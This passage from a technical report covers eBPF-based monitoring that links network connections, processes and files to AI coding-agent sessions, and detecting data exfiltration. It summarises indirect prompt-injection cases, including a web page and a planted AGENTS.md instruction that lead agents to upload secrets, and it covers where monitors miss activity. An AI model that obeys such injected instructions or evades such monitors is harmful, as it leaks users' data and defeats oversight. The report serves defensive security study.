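The most important helper function is `bpf_get_current_pid_tgid`, which returns a 64-bit value whose upper half identifies the process and whose lower half identifies the thread. Confusingly, the kernel calls the thread's number a PID and the process's number a thread-group ID (TGID). Process 4112 has one thread, so both halves are 4112. A sensor that used the lower half by mistake would report a harness with 20 threads as 20 processes.

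Other helpers return the user and group, the ID of the cgroup, and a short name for the program. The short name is weak evidence, because a process can change it. Kondukto's *kntrl*, an eBPF monitor for automated build machines, replaces it with the name of the executable from `/proc`. For process 4112, that name identifies only the Python interpreter. To learn which script was running, the sensor has to copy the command line when the process calls `execve`.

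For TCP, one record at `connect` gives the destination of the whole connection. A UDP socket can send each datagram to a different address, so the sensor also needs a hook on `sendmsg` and a separate record for each destination. The kernel normally chooses the local port during the `connect` call, so the sensor has to read it when the call returns.

### Linking packets to the process

The current task is unreliable at a packet hook because the kernel often transmits data later than the process writes it. If the receiver can't accept more data, TCP holds the rest until an acknowledgement arrives. The kernel handles the acknowledgement in an interrupt, when the processor may be running an unrelated database server. An eBPF program that read the current task at the packet hook would then attribute process 4112's packet to the database. Retransmissions have the same problem, and the last packets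 may leave after process 4112 has exited.

A program at a packet hook should instead use helpers that read the socket to which the packet belongs. These give the socket owner's user ID, the socket's cgroup and a "socket cookie", but no process ID. According to the Linux man-pages, the cookie is an 8-byte number that stays the same for the life of the socket and that programs can assume is unique. The cookie is also available at the `connect` hook, so the sensor can join the two places:

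1. At `connect`, it reads the cookie and stores process 4112's identifiers in a map under that number.
2. At the packet hook, it reads the cookie from the packet's socket and looks up the entry.
3. It adds the packet's size to the total for that entry.

When a packet passes from a container's network interface into the host's network code, it usually loses its link to the socket, and the cookie helper then returns 0. A cgroup packet hook runs before this happens, so it is a better place than the host's outer interface to count a container's traffic.

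Socket-local storage can replace the map. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF_MAP_TYPE_SK_STORAGE* describes values that the kernel keeps with each socket and frees when the socket or the map is removed. With an ordinary map, the sensor has to delete each entry itself. Many tools avoid this by using maps that discard the least recently used entry when full, as Kondukto does. Such a map can lose the owner of a connection that stays open but idle for hours, a problem that socket-local storage doesn't have. eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_SK_STORAGE* notes that this storage has been available since Linux 5.2 and that user space can read a value only if it holds a file descriptor for that socket. A sensor therefore still has to send its results through the ring buffer.

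The cookie has no meaning outside the machine, so an analyst needs the source and destination addresses and ports to match a connection with a firewall's log. In *Lateral Movement Identification in Cross-Cloud Deployment*, Poeng and Schumacher combine these four values into an identifier and link it to process IDs in an eBPF map to trace an attack from one container to the next. They note that whether the identifier is unique depends on the network's configuration, including address translation. In the example, the container's source address and port might be 172.17.0.5 and 50514, while the firewall records the host's address and perhaps another port. The analyst then needs data from the sensor or the kernel's translation table to link the container's address and port to those in the firewall's log.

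The complete record for process 4112 could look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the sensor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Process and thread | 4112, 4112 | Current task at `connect` |
| Process number inside the container | 27 | PID namespace |
| Start time | 8,214.07 seconds after boot | Process-creation event |
| Ancestors | 4107 (shell), 4100 (harness) | Process-creation events |
| Program | Python, running the build script | Command line at `execve` |
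| User | 1000 | Current task at `connect` |
| Container | `agent-build`, cgroup 58213 | Cgroup ID and the container runtime |
| Socket cookie | 90417 | Socket at `connect` |
| Source | 172.17.0.5, port 50514 | Socket when `connect` returns |
| Destination | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Arguments of `connect` |
| Host name | uploads.example.net | Earlier DNS answer |
| Bytes sent | 1,794 in 9 packets | Packet hook, added up by cookie |

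The byte count is much larger than the 412-byte file because it includes packet headers, the TLS handshake and the web request around the file.

### From cgroup to container and pod

The kernel has no object called a container, so a sensor has to infer the container from other kernel objects, such as cgroups. A container runtime, the program that starts containers, normally creates a cgroup for each container and puts the container's ID in the name of the cgroup's directory. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, groups them into pods and places the cgroups of each pod's containers under a parent directory whose name includes the pod's ID.

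The sensor's user-space process reads these directories and builds a table that maps cgroup IDs to paths. It can then get the readable names of the container, image and pod from the runtime or Kubernetes. It should do this when the container starts, because the directory disappears when the container ends and a later lookup would fail.

Some containers create cgroups inside their own, for example to manage several services. Process 4112's cgroup would then be a subdirectory that the runtime does not list. For this case, the Linux man-pages document a helper that returns the socket's ancestor cgroup at a chosen level of the hierarchy. Cgroup IDs also distinguish containers in the same pod, which all share one IP address.

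A process and its socket can belong to different cgroups, because the kernel records a socket's cgroup when a process creates the socket. If a process in another container later receives the socket, the helper that reads the cgroup from the packet's socket still returns the original container's cgroup. Investigators should know whether their sensor stores the process's cgroup or the socket's.

### One container for each session

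If each container runs only one agent session, identifying the container also identifies the session. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, used this arrangement to build ACE, a collection of 4,047 recorded agent sessions for comparing kernel records with application-level records. They started each session in a new Docker container and attached a separate copy of `strace` to the container's first process. `strace` is an older tool that records system calls through the kernel's debugging interface instead of eBPF. It follows every child process, and the container's PID namespace keeps other sessions' processes out of the process tree. Each copy wrote to its own log.

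Ten runs of three simultaneous sessions tested the separation, with each session's activity given a distinctive tag. The 30 sessions produced 8,240 events, and no session's log contained an event with another session's tag. Events within a session depend on each other, so the strength of this test depends more on the number of sessions than on the number of events. Zero failures in 30 sessions would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The sessions were also small, averaging about 275 events, compared with 3,500 in the main collection. The design of PID namespaces is probably stronger evidence of separation than this test.

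The check also measured only whether foreign events appeared in a log, not whether each log contained all of its own session's events. King and colleagues list three kinds of agent that their method does not cover: those that run directly on a shared host without a wrapper, those that started before the sensor, and those inside code editors or desktop applications. Many developers use an agent inside an editor that also runs their own commands.

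An eBPF sensor can use the same arrangement, with the cgroup ID as the session ID. Unlike in ACE, the sensor's programs and records can stay outside the container. ACE kept `strace` and its log inside the container, which had permission to trace processes, so King and colleagues had to assume that the agent would not interfere with the sensor.

### Process numbers and where to keep state

If the harness logs process numbers, they will be the container's numbers, such as 27 for process 4112, and an analyst has to translate them before comparing the log with the sensor's records. The file `/proc/4112/status` on the host lists both numbers. Kondukto's instructions for running kntrl in Docker include access to the host's PID namespace, so that kntrl's user-space part gets the same process numbers as the kernel.

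Linux also reuses process numbers. The traditional limit is 32,768, although many current distributions raise it to about four million. Threads take numbers from the same range. A build that starts 100 processes a second would use up 32,768 numbers in under six minutes. If the sensor still lists 4112 as an agent process when the kernel gives that number to a backup program, it will attribute the backup's traffic to the agent. Combining the process number with the process's start time makes the identity unique.

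Agent-Warden, the process and file monitor, can store information about a process in two ways. The first is an eBPF hash map keyed by process number. Cui and colleagues note that this method needs explicit cleanup and careful handling of reused numbers, but works on older kernels. The second is task-local storage, which attaches the information to the kernel's own object for the process. The kernel deletes the two together, so a new process 4112 starts with no information from the old one. For processes with several threads, Agent-Warden keeps the information on the main thread's object and uses it for events from the other threads.

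In Cui and colleagues' tests, the two methods had the same overhead on an ARM machine, and their difference on an x86 machine was smaller than the standard deviations. Both methods also reconstructed every expected link in 30 runs of a fixed scenario on each machine. The scenario did not force the kernel to reuse a number, so the argument for task-local storage is based on its design, not on a measured reduction in errors.

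Agent-Warden does not yet track network connections. A sensor that does could likewise keep its data about each socket in a map or in storage attached to the socket. The choice matters less for sockets because the kernel does not reuse socket cookies, so a stale map entry wastes memory but doesn't attribute a new connection to an old process.

### Connections with more than one responsible process

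The opener, sender and initiator are often different processes:

| Situation | Opener | Sender | Initiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 4112 uploads the file | 4112 | 4112 | Harness |
| A worker inherits its parent's socket | Parent | Worker | Process that gave the worker its task |
| A harness reuses one connection for several sessions | Harness | Harness | Session that made the request |
| A local DNS resolver forwards a query | Resolver | Resolver | Process that asked for the name |

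A child process inherits its parent's open sockets. If process 4112 connected to 203.0.113.20 and then started a worker that uploaded the file, a sensor that hooks only `connect` would attribute the upload to 4112. To find the worker, the sensor also needs a hook on the calls that send data. Both processes use the same socket, so the socket cookie links the two events. Unrelated processes can also pass an open socket to each other, and then the process lineage does not connect the opener with the sender.

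Kondukto's kntrl finds connections that were opened before the sensor started by reading the kernel's list of TCP connections at startup. The list contains addresses and ports but no process IDs, so a tool has to search the open files of every process to find who holds each socket. The search finds the processes that currently hold the socket but cannot show which process opened it.

A harness that serves several agent sessions may pool its connections to the model's provider, keeping a few open and using them for all sessions. The kernel records one `connect` call for each connection, perhaps hours before the request of interest, and every later write comes from the same process. The sensor can therefore identify the opener and sender correctly without identifying the session. To identify the session, it has to attribute individual requests, which normally requires plaintext capture. With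 HTTP/2, even one write can contain data from two requests.

DNS resolvers are the most common example of services that send traffic for other processes. Many Linux systems run a local resolver, a background service that looks up names for all programs and caches the answers. When process 4112 looks up uploads.example.net, the resolver sends the query that leaves the machine. A sensor can record process 4112's request to the resolver and match it to the outgoing query by name and time. If the resolver has already cached the answer, it sends no query, so the sensor has nothing to match. If two processes request the same name at once, the resolver may send one query for both.

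A very short-lived process may exit before the sensor has finished identifying it. The eBPF program runs during the `connect` call, so it records the process even if the process exits a millisecond later. But a sensor that then looks up the program's name in `/proc` may find that the entry is gone or, in rare cases, belongs to a new process with the same number. The sensor can avoid this by copying the name and command line when the process starts. It should also record the parent then. If the shell, process 4107, exits before its child, process 4112, the kernel assigns the child a new parent, often the system's first process. Cui and colleagues report this limitation in Agent-Warden, which links a finished process to its parent at exit and so may choose the wrong one.

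### Names from DNS answers

The host name in the record comes from an earlier DNS answer. In the example, the sensor captures an answer that gives 203.0.113.20 as the address of uploads.example.net, and stores the name and address with the process that asked. When process 4112 connects to 203.0.113.20 a few milliseconds later, the sensor looks up the address among recent answers and adds the name to the connection's record. Kondukto's kntrl captures the answers with a hook on the kernel function that delivers UDP data to a process. Before applying its rules, kntrl adds the DNS names, the server name from the TLS handshake and the process's ancestors to the record.

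A reverse lookup returns the name that an IP address's owner has published for it, which may differ from the name the program originally looked up in DNS. A sample record in Kondukto's documentation, for a connection from `curl`, contains the name lb-140-82-114-22-iad.github.com. This looks like the result of a reverse lookup, since a person would normally request github.com. The name still identifies GitHub, but for a rented server, a reverse lookup often identifies only the hosting company.

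Content delivery networks make this join ambiguous because many sites can share one address. Suppose a model provider and a photo-sharing site both use 198.51.100.7. If the sensor has seen both names in DNS answers, it cannot determine from the address alone which site a later connection was for. Storing the process with each answer helps if process 4112, which made the connection, looked up only one of the names. If it looked up both, the sensor needs the server name from the TLS handshake or the plaintext request.

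Canale and Soulis measured how quickly this kind of join fails when a tool starts monitoring only after the DNS lookup. Their Windows tool, Agent Detector, normally scans once an hour. It lists processes and TCP connections, then searches Windows' DNS cache for the names of known AI services. For the test, they ran agents that each kept one connection open to one of four providers behind shared networks, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. They repeated this three times.

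All the connections stayed open, but Agent Detector could not name the provider for any of them after 295 seconds. For three of the four providers, the names from cached DNS answers lasted two to five minutes. OpenAI's DNS answers are valid for at most 60 seconds, and its name was available for 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. Agent Detector identified the provider in 168 of the 288 scans.

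Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that it uses only for its API, so Agent Detector could recognize those connections without DNS. An eBPF sensor that stores the DNS name with the connection also avoids the time limit. Shared addresses are still a problem for it, and it has no name for a connection if the lookup happened before the sensor started.

### Periodic scans and event capture

In the same study, Canale and Soulis tested how much activity scans miss. They ran an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call, and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The connection was open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 of those, or 38% of all scans. It found both the connection and one of the agent's brief shell commands in only four scans.

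Regular scans can be worse, because their timing may match the agent's. In the main test, Agent Detector scanned at nearly the same moments in every run. It found this agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The difference came from the timing of the scans rather than the extra rights. In the runs that missed the agent, the last scan ran up to a second later than in the others, just after the connection had closed.

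An agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan went undetected. With one scan an hour, a five-second process has about a 1 in 700 chance of running when the scan happens. Process 4112 would probably finish in less than five seconds.

Event capture records each connection when it happens, so it does not depend on a scan running at the right moment. Canale and Soulis did not test it, but they describe how Sysmon, a Windows logging tool, could continuously record new processes, connections and DNS queries. An eBPF sensor collects the same kinds of event on Linux, but it does some work for every event and can lose events when its buffer is full. A scan of the Windows machine took 0.15 seconds, which adds up to under ten seconds of processor time a day. Scans also find things that produce no new event, such as installed software and old connections. Kondukto's tool combines the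 two methods by reading existing connections once and then following events.

### Behavioral twins

A correct process record still may not show what kind of activity it describes. Canale and Soulis make this argument with "behavioral twins", two programs that act identically but use different services. They describe a running program p as

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)),

where β(p) is its behavior, such as its process tree and the number and timing of its connections, and ι(p) is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs a and b are twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only β must give both the same result. If a is an AI agent and b is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

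One test compared Agent Detector with two simple rules on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, all run on one computer. Three of the harmless workloads were twins, which ran the same scripts as agents but contacted services such as the Python package index instead of a model. The first rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had a connection to port 443 and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The second applied the same conditions to all programs. The first rule found nine of the 12 agents and the second found ten, but both also flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install`. Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the harmless workloads and found all 12 agents in most runs.

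The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Canale and Soulis corrected two errors in Agent Detector after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and every scan ran within seconds of an agent's start, while the DNS names were still available. In separate tests of its limits, Agent Detector missed an agent that used an unlisted relay and another inside a virtual machine. The two simple rules fail on the twins by definition, so the false alarm for `npm install`, which nobody had designed as a twin, is more useful evidence. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector with more detailed timing data might separate real agents from ordinary scripts, and AgentPrint's results on traffic patterns suggest that this is possible.

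Another process could also look almost identical to process 4112. If the same script uploaded a 412-byte build report to the company's own server, the process tree, container, system calls and message size could all be the same, and only the destination and the file's content would differ.

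## Linking a connection to the agent instruction behind it

Even a complete record of a process leaves out the instruction that led it to upload a file. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to build a project and upload the build report to 203.0.113.20. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python sends the file. In another session, the user asks only for the build, but the agent reads a web page containing an instruction to upload the report to the same address. If the model follows that instruction, the harness starts the same programs and Python makes the same system calls. The sensor's records of the two sessions differ only in details such as times and process numbers.

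System-level records do not show the purpose of an action. The sensor in *ADR* (2026), a system for detecting attacks carried out through AI agents in companies, therefore also collects the user's request and the model's reasoning.

An indirect prompt injection is text in a web page or file that acts as an instruction to the model. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defense against such injections, sorts tool calls into two categories. A call is "intent-supported" if the user's task accounts for it, and "observation-driven" if it required influence from web pages, files or other tool results beyond what the task warrants. Agents legitimately take facts from what they read, such as a version number from a README file, so a command that contains text from a page may still be intent-supported. The counterfactual test is whether the task would still justify the call if the page could supply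 only evidence and parameters.

System calls don't show which instruction led an agent to open a connection. A sensor can help by finding the exchange with the model that led to the connection, so that a person or another model can read it and judge what caused the action.

### AgentSight's three signals

AgentSight links the model traffic from its TLS probes to kernel events using three signals that Zheng and colleagues describe:

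- Process lineage connects an event to the agent if the process descends from the harness.
- Temporal proximity connects an event to a model response if the event follows within a short window, which the implementation sets at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching connects an event to a response if a file name, URL or command in the response also appears in the arguments of a later system call.

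All three signals are strong for the start of the build script. The shell, process 4107, is a child of the harness, starts perhaps 40 milliseconds after the model's response, and has the command from that response in its arguments. The upload is harder to link. The script contains the server's address, so the address might not appear in the model's response. If the script also compiles code for two minutes before uploading, the connection falls far outside the time window, and process lineage is the only signal left. Lineage identifies the agent, but a session may include dozens of model responses, and lineage can't show which one led to the upload.

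Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together establish causal relationships "definitively". That claim is too strong for a method based on timing and matching text, and they don't give a rule for cases where the signals disagree.

In the second stage, AgentSight formats the linked events as a structured log and gives it to another language model instructed to act as a security analyst. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It can compare the agent's actions with the user's goal, which the three signals don't allow. The analysis runs asynchronously because it is slow and costs money, so the result may arrive after the data has left the machine.

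Zheng and colleagues tested both stages on the injection described at the start of this report, in which a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the request for the page to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

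This single case study shows that the method can work on an attack within one session and one process tree. It provides no detection rate, and no false-alarm rate because it did not include a set of harmless sessions. The trace that the second model receives also contains the injected text, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether such text can influence the assessment.

### When several processes fit

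Time windows become less reliable when agents work in parallel. In another AgentSight case study, six cooperating agents produced 3,153 events even after the merging step. If two of those agents each start Python within 200 milliseconds, both processes fall inside the window for either agent's model response.

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, argue that matching by timestamp is unsafe in such conditions, and also when several tasks share a process or a wrapper program starts the real one. They consider a wrong attribution potentially more harmful than an admitted gap, because it can blame one agent for another's action. Their system records a link only if exactly one process fits. For a command s from the agent's log, let K(s) be the set of observed processes that match it within the time window. The link φ(s) is then

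φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means that the system makes no link. The window lasts at most three seconds by default and closes earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process matches if its program name, the start of its command line or its full list of arguments agrees with the command. ExecWeave labels every such link as inferred and non-causal.

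Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event streams. When several processes matched, ExecWeave made no link, while a variant that always chose the nearest process made false links. But ExecWeave could name the wrong process when they removed the true one from the record and left a similar process as the only candidate. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well on these tests, so they don't show that the more elaborate matching helps.

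ExecWeave's portable collector can miss short-lived processes because it checks the process list at intervals. It found 18 of 30 processes that lived for about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. An eBPF sensor doesn't rely on such scans, but it can also miss processes if its ring buffer fills up and events are lost.

### Delay and handover through files

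A more basic objection is that an agent's instruction can take effect long after the agent has exited. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script and schedules it with cron, the system's scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a network connection. Cron started when the machine did, so neither it nor the new process descends from the harness, and AgentSight's filter excludes the connection. Even if the filter let it through, the connection would fall well outside the time window, and widening the window to an hour would make every other event from that hour a candidate.

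Bao and colleagues infer this failure from AgentSight's design. They did not run AgentSight on the example, and they list such comparisons as future work. The inference is sound for the method the AgentSight paper describes, because two of its three signals cannot apply and the third has no events to work on.

The files are the only connection between the agent and the later process, so a sensor has to record which processes influenced them. It can do this by attaching a provenance label to the agent's process and copying the label to whatever that process influences, including files. When another process uses a labeled file, it receives the label too, however much later that happens.

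### Agent-Warden's propagation rules

Cui and colleagues define four rules for copying a marker in Agent-Warden:

1. A new process inherits its parent's marker, and a process keeps its marker when it loads a different program.
2. When a marked process successfully writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked.
3. When an unmarked process successfully reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
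4. When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes marked.

Renaming a file preserves its marker, because Agent-Warden attaches the marker to the inode, the kernel's object for the file itself, rather than to the name. The paper expresses the rules as one equation:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)).

The row τ(t) has a 0 or 1 for each process and file at step t, where 1 means marked. The matrix C(t) describes a single event and contains one 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The symbol ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and ∨ is "or". If process u writes to file v, the equation sets v's entry to 1 if either u or v was already marked and leaves all other entries unchanged, so an event can add a mark but never remove one.

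The exit rule deliberately overestimates. When a marked child process exits, Agent-Warden marks its parent, even though the parent may ignore what the child did, to keep short-lived helper processes connected to the rest of the activity. The rule also helps make up for the fact that Agent-Warden does not track pipes, a common way for a program to pass its output to another. In Cui and colleagues' test, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script started a small program to read it. The small program's exit marked the monitoring script, so when the script next wrote to its own log, the log was marked too.

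In the same test, a background service read one of the agent's files tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still linked the read to the agent. Langfuse, a platform for application-level logs, ran on the same workload but had no record of the read. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can connect separate programs if they pass a shared trace identifier, but an ordinary file does not carry one.

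Agent-Warden's marker has only two values, so it can show that a monitored agent may have influenced a process, but not which of the agent's instructions was responsible. The current version also does not track network connections, so it can follow a file to a process that later reads it, but cannot follow the data from there to a server.

### AgentLoupe's chain identifiers

AgentLoupe uses a number instead of a two-valued marker. When its TLS probe recognizes a new, independent prompt on its way to the model, the kernel assigns a new chain identifier to the thread that sent the prompt and to its TLS stream. Child processes inherit the identifier, and files receive it when a labeled process writes to them. A process that opens or executes a labeled file takes the file's identifier. Connecting or sending also stores the identifier with the socket, and a process that receives data takes the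 identifier from the socket.

An invented trace of a scheduled job illustrates these rules:

1. At 10:00 the harness sends a user's prompt to the model, and the sensor assigns chain 31 to the sending thread.
2. The harness starts process 4120, which inherits chain 31.
3. Process 4120 writes a script and a schedule entry, so both files now carry chain 31.
4. The harness and process 4120 exit, but the labels on the two files remain.
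5. At 11:00 the scheduler opens the schedule entry and starts process 9630. This process executes the script and takes chain 31 from it.
6. Process 9630 connects to 203.0.113.20. The sensor stores chain 31 with the socket and includes it in the connection's record.

An analyst who starts from the connection can look up chain 31 and read the prompt from an hour earlier. No step depends on the time between events or on a common ancestor.

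Bao and colleagues ran such a scheduled job with a script designed to give an outsider interactive control of the machine, although in the test it only connected back to the same machine. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries and linked the scheduled process to the agent's session. A language model then analyzed the linked events, gave them a threat level of 5 with 0.95 confidence, and reported both the schedule entry and the connection.

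All five of the agent's exchanges with the model in this test belonged to one chain. The identifier therefore narrows the search to a group of exchanges, which an analyst still has to read to find the one that produced the script. In both sessions at the start of this section, the upload would probably carry the identifier of the user prompt's chain, because the web page enters the agent's context in the middle of a task rather than as a new prompt. The identifier leads to the right conversation, and the captured text includes the page. It does not show whether the page caused the upload, which is the counterfactual question AttriGuard addresses.

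Labels provide more information when the injected instruction comes from a file. In Bao and colleagues' other test, one session wrote a hidden instruction into AGENTS.md, a file from which coding agents read a project's rules. A later session loaded the file and ran the instructed command after an ordinary user request. That request started a new chain, but AgentLoupe also stored a link to the chain during which the file was written. The 126 log entries therefore connected the command to both the session that ran it and the earlier session that planted the instruction. The analyzing model reported the attack with 0.90 confidence.

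### Labels on too much, or on too little

A label records possible influence, and a sensor can apply too few labels (under-labeling) or too many (over-labeling). *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) warns of corresponding errors in records of all activity on a machine: a missing event can break a connection and hide an important flow of information, while a false one can implicate a harmless process.

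Over-labelling is worst for long-running processes. *HADES* (2024), which presents a detector for attacks on company networks, describes the cause, dependency explosion, in which a cautious system treats every input to a process as a possible cause of every later output. If a harness reads 200 files and then opens 50 connections, the record contains 10,000 possible file-to-connection links, of which perhaps only a handful are real.

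The scheduler in the example has the same problem. It opened the agent's schedule entry, so under AgentLoupe's rules it takes the chain 31 label. Unless something intervenes, every job it starts afterwards inherits the label, including the nightly backup. Bao and colleagues do not report what happened to the scheduler's other jobs in their test.

Security researchers had worked on this problem before AI agents. *After the Breach* (2024), a survey of how companies respond to attacks, describes the traditional remedy of splitting a long-running process into units, so that an output can depend only on inputs from the same unit. It also describes Morse, a system whose labels weaken as data moves from one object to the next. AgentLoupe applies the idea of units by starting a new chain for each independent prompt. It also blocks attempts to replace a newer label with an older one or to copy a label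 into another session, but records them so that an analyst can still follow the link. Operators can add expiry times and lists of paths to ignore.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with AgentSight's, takes a stricter approach. It uses labels to enforce rules on agents, and the labels normally accumulate and never disappear. This keeps old influences on record, but more and more objects become restricted over a long session. As a practical remedy, the paper suggests starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels, though this would also remove labels that are still correct.

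*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, compares labeling a whole session with labeling each item in an agent's memory. A session label cannot miss an influence within the session, but it makes everything in the session look equally suspect. Item labels are more useful, but hostile text can obscure which source an item came from, so the label may omit the true source.

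Under-labelling usually starts with an event that the sensor doesn't track. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) lists choosing which kernel objects and events to capture as one of the main difficulties of such systems. Agent-Warden, for example, does not track files that a program maps into its memory, memory that processes share, or requests through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. Its file labels exist only in the kernel's memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, and the kernel may discard them earlier under severe memory pressure. A scheduled job that runs after a restart would then have no link to the agent, even though its script is still on the disk. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which also lose their contents at a restart.

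Bao and colleagues state that AgentLoupe's false-positive and false-negative rates have not been measured, and that measuring them will require workloads whose true chains of cause and effect are known. Their claim that labels make attribution "definitive" is therefore best read as describing the mechanism, which copies identifiers by fixed rules instead of guessing from timing. Those rules can still copy a label to the wrong process. The 30 successful runs of Agent-Warden mentioned earlier don't establish error rates either, because they repeated one scenario and checked only whether the expected links appeared.

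### What the linking costs

The published overheads come from very different tests:

| System | Work of the monitor | Workload | Repetitions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, original test | Model traffic and system events | Claude Code exploring a repository, writing code, compiling | 3 | 3.4%, 4.9%, 0.4% |
| AgentSight, tested by AgentLoupe's team | The same | Claude Code on three other tasks of these kinds | 5 | 4.5%, 2.5%, 1.7% |
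| AgentLoupe | The same kinds of event, plus labels | The same tasks as in the row above | 5 | 4.5%, 8.0%, 7.7% |
| Agent-Warden | Markers on processes and files | 1,000 artificial cycles of starting processes and using files | 90 | 0.2 to 3.5% |
| ActPlane | Labels and checks of 32 rules | Replay of 68 agent actions; compiling the Linux kernel | 3 | 1.9%, 6.5% |
| ExecWeave | Repeated scans, without eBPF | Artificial file and process work | 10 or 30 pairs | 62 to 409% |

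The abstract of the AgentSight paper reports an overhead of "less than 3%". The average across the three tasks was 2.9%, and two of them had a higher overhead than that. The current version's documentation says "less than 3% CPU overhead", but Zheng and colleagues measured running time, not processor use. By coincidence, the three figures from AgentLoupe's team also average 2.9%.

The differences between these averages are weak evidence of which system is more efficient. AgentSight's original coding task took 22.5 seconds without monitoring, while the one in AgentLoupe's test took 100, and the compilations took 92 and 23 seconds respectively. The teams also used different machines, kernels and versions of Claude Code. Random variation matters too, because one model response taking a second longer would account for nearly all of the 1.1 seconds that AgentSight appeared to add to its coding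 task.

Agent-Warden's 90 repetitions avoid that problem because the workload involves no model. The overhead was at most 1.1% on an x86 machine and 3.5% on an ARM machine. But Agent-Warden doesn't capture model traffic or track connections, so it does less work than AgentSight or AgentLoupe.

The overhead also depends on which operations a workload performs. Zheng and colleagues timed individual system calls under ActPlane with one rule loaded. Opening a file took 1.24 microseconds instead of 0.58, more than twice as long, while starting a program took 264 microseconds instead of 248, an increase of 6%. A workload that mostly starts programs will therefore have a lower percentage overhead than one that mostly opens files. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds, and the overhead for compiling the kernel was as much as 8.4%.

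The most informative comparison comes from AgentLoupe's own test, in which Bao and colleagues ran the same tasks on the same machine with and without labels. Labels accounted for about 3 percentage points of the overhead for exploring the repository, 5 for writing code and 8 for compiling. This order is plausible because a compiler opens many files and starts many processes, and AgentLoupe may have to look up or copy a label each time. The agent also spends little time waiting for the model during compilation.

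## Deciding whether a connection is exfiltration

A transfer is exfiltration if it sends protected data to a recipient and nobody entitled to decide has authorized that recipient to have the data. Process 4112's upload would not qualify if the credentials file contained only dummy keys for a test, or if 203.0.113.20 were the company's own password store and the user had asked for a backup there. As with behavioral twins, the connection record could look the same in either case as it would for exfiltration.

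That record can identify at most the recipient, and often it shows only a service such as GitHub, not which of the service's millions of accounts received the data. File events and plaintext capture can help show which data left. The authorization exists only in a policy or a user's request, and a program can't check it until someone has written it down precisely. Detection methods therefore use substitutes, such as treating an unfamiliar destination as unauthorized.

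These substitutes fail in a variant of the example in which the build script posts the same credentials file to api.github.com as the text of a new issue. The operator permits connections to GitHub because the build already uses it. The post is exfiltration if outsiders can read the issue, but it may be acceptable if only the team that owns the credentials can read it.

### Permitted and familiar destinations

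The simplest method is an allowlist, which permits connections to listed destinations and reports or blocks all others. Security engineers developed many of the current eBPF allowlist tools for build runners, the machines that automatically build and test software when a developer submits a change. Like a coding agent's container, a build runner runs other people's code, often holds credentials and needs some network access.

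Kondukto's kntrl allows connections to destinations listed by host name, address or address range. An entry for github.com also covers its subdomains but not evil-github.com. In the example, a policy with this entry would block the connection to uploads.example.net but allow the post to api.github.com. The sample policy in Kondukto's documentation also allows every host under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can rent storage.

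Rules about processes can narrow the list. A kntrl profile can restrict the package manager npm to its own registry, and another kind of rule can block the download tool `curl` if npm is one of its ancestor processes. A profile that limited Python to the Python package index would stop process 4112 from posting to GitHub but still let Git push code there. It would also block every legitimate Python script's connections to GitHub.

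A learned baseline replaces the handwritten list with a record of past behavior. According to StepSecurity's product page *CI/CD Security*, the company's Harden-Runner tool learns each job's outbound destinations until they are stable, then flags deviations. StepSecurity's *Workflow Runs* adds that the tool links each outbound call to a step of the job and suggests a blocking policy based on current and past runs. If one of those runs was compromised, the suggested policy may permit the attacker's server.

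Baselines probably work less well for agents than for builds. A build job repeats nearly the same steps each time, whereas an agent may read a different documentation site for every task. An operator can still learn a baseline for predictable traffic, such as the harness's own connections.

### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

In the best-known case, a baseline on build runners detected the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable build component that lists which files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, dates the malicious commit to 16:57:45 UTC on March 14 and reports that it was added to all 361 tagged versions. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, puts the start of the incident about an hour earlier.

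The altered component downloaded a Python script from gist.githubusercontent.com, where GitHub hosts text snippets from its users. The script read the memory of the process that runs the build job. The component then extracted the job's secrets, encoded them and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

Harden-Runner flagged the connection to gist.githubusercontent.com because the job had not contacted that host before. That connection downloaded the attack script and did not carry the secrets out. Sharma found no evidence that the secrets were sent to any remote network destination. They became public through the build log, which a runner sends to GitHub as part of every job, so an allowlist has to permit that traffic.

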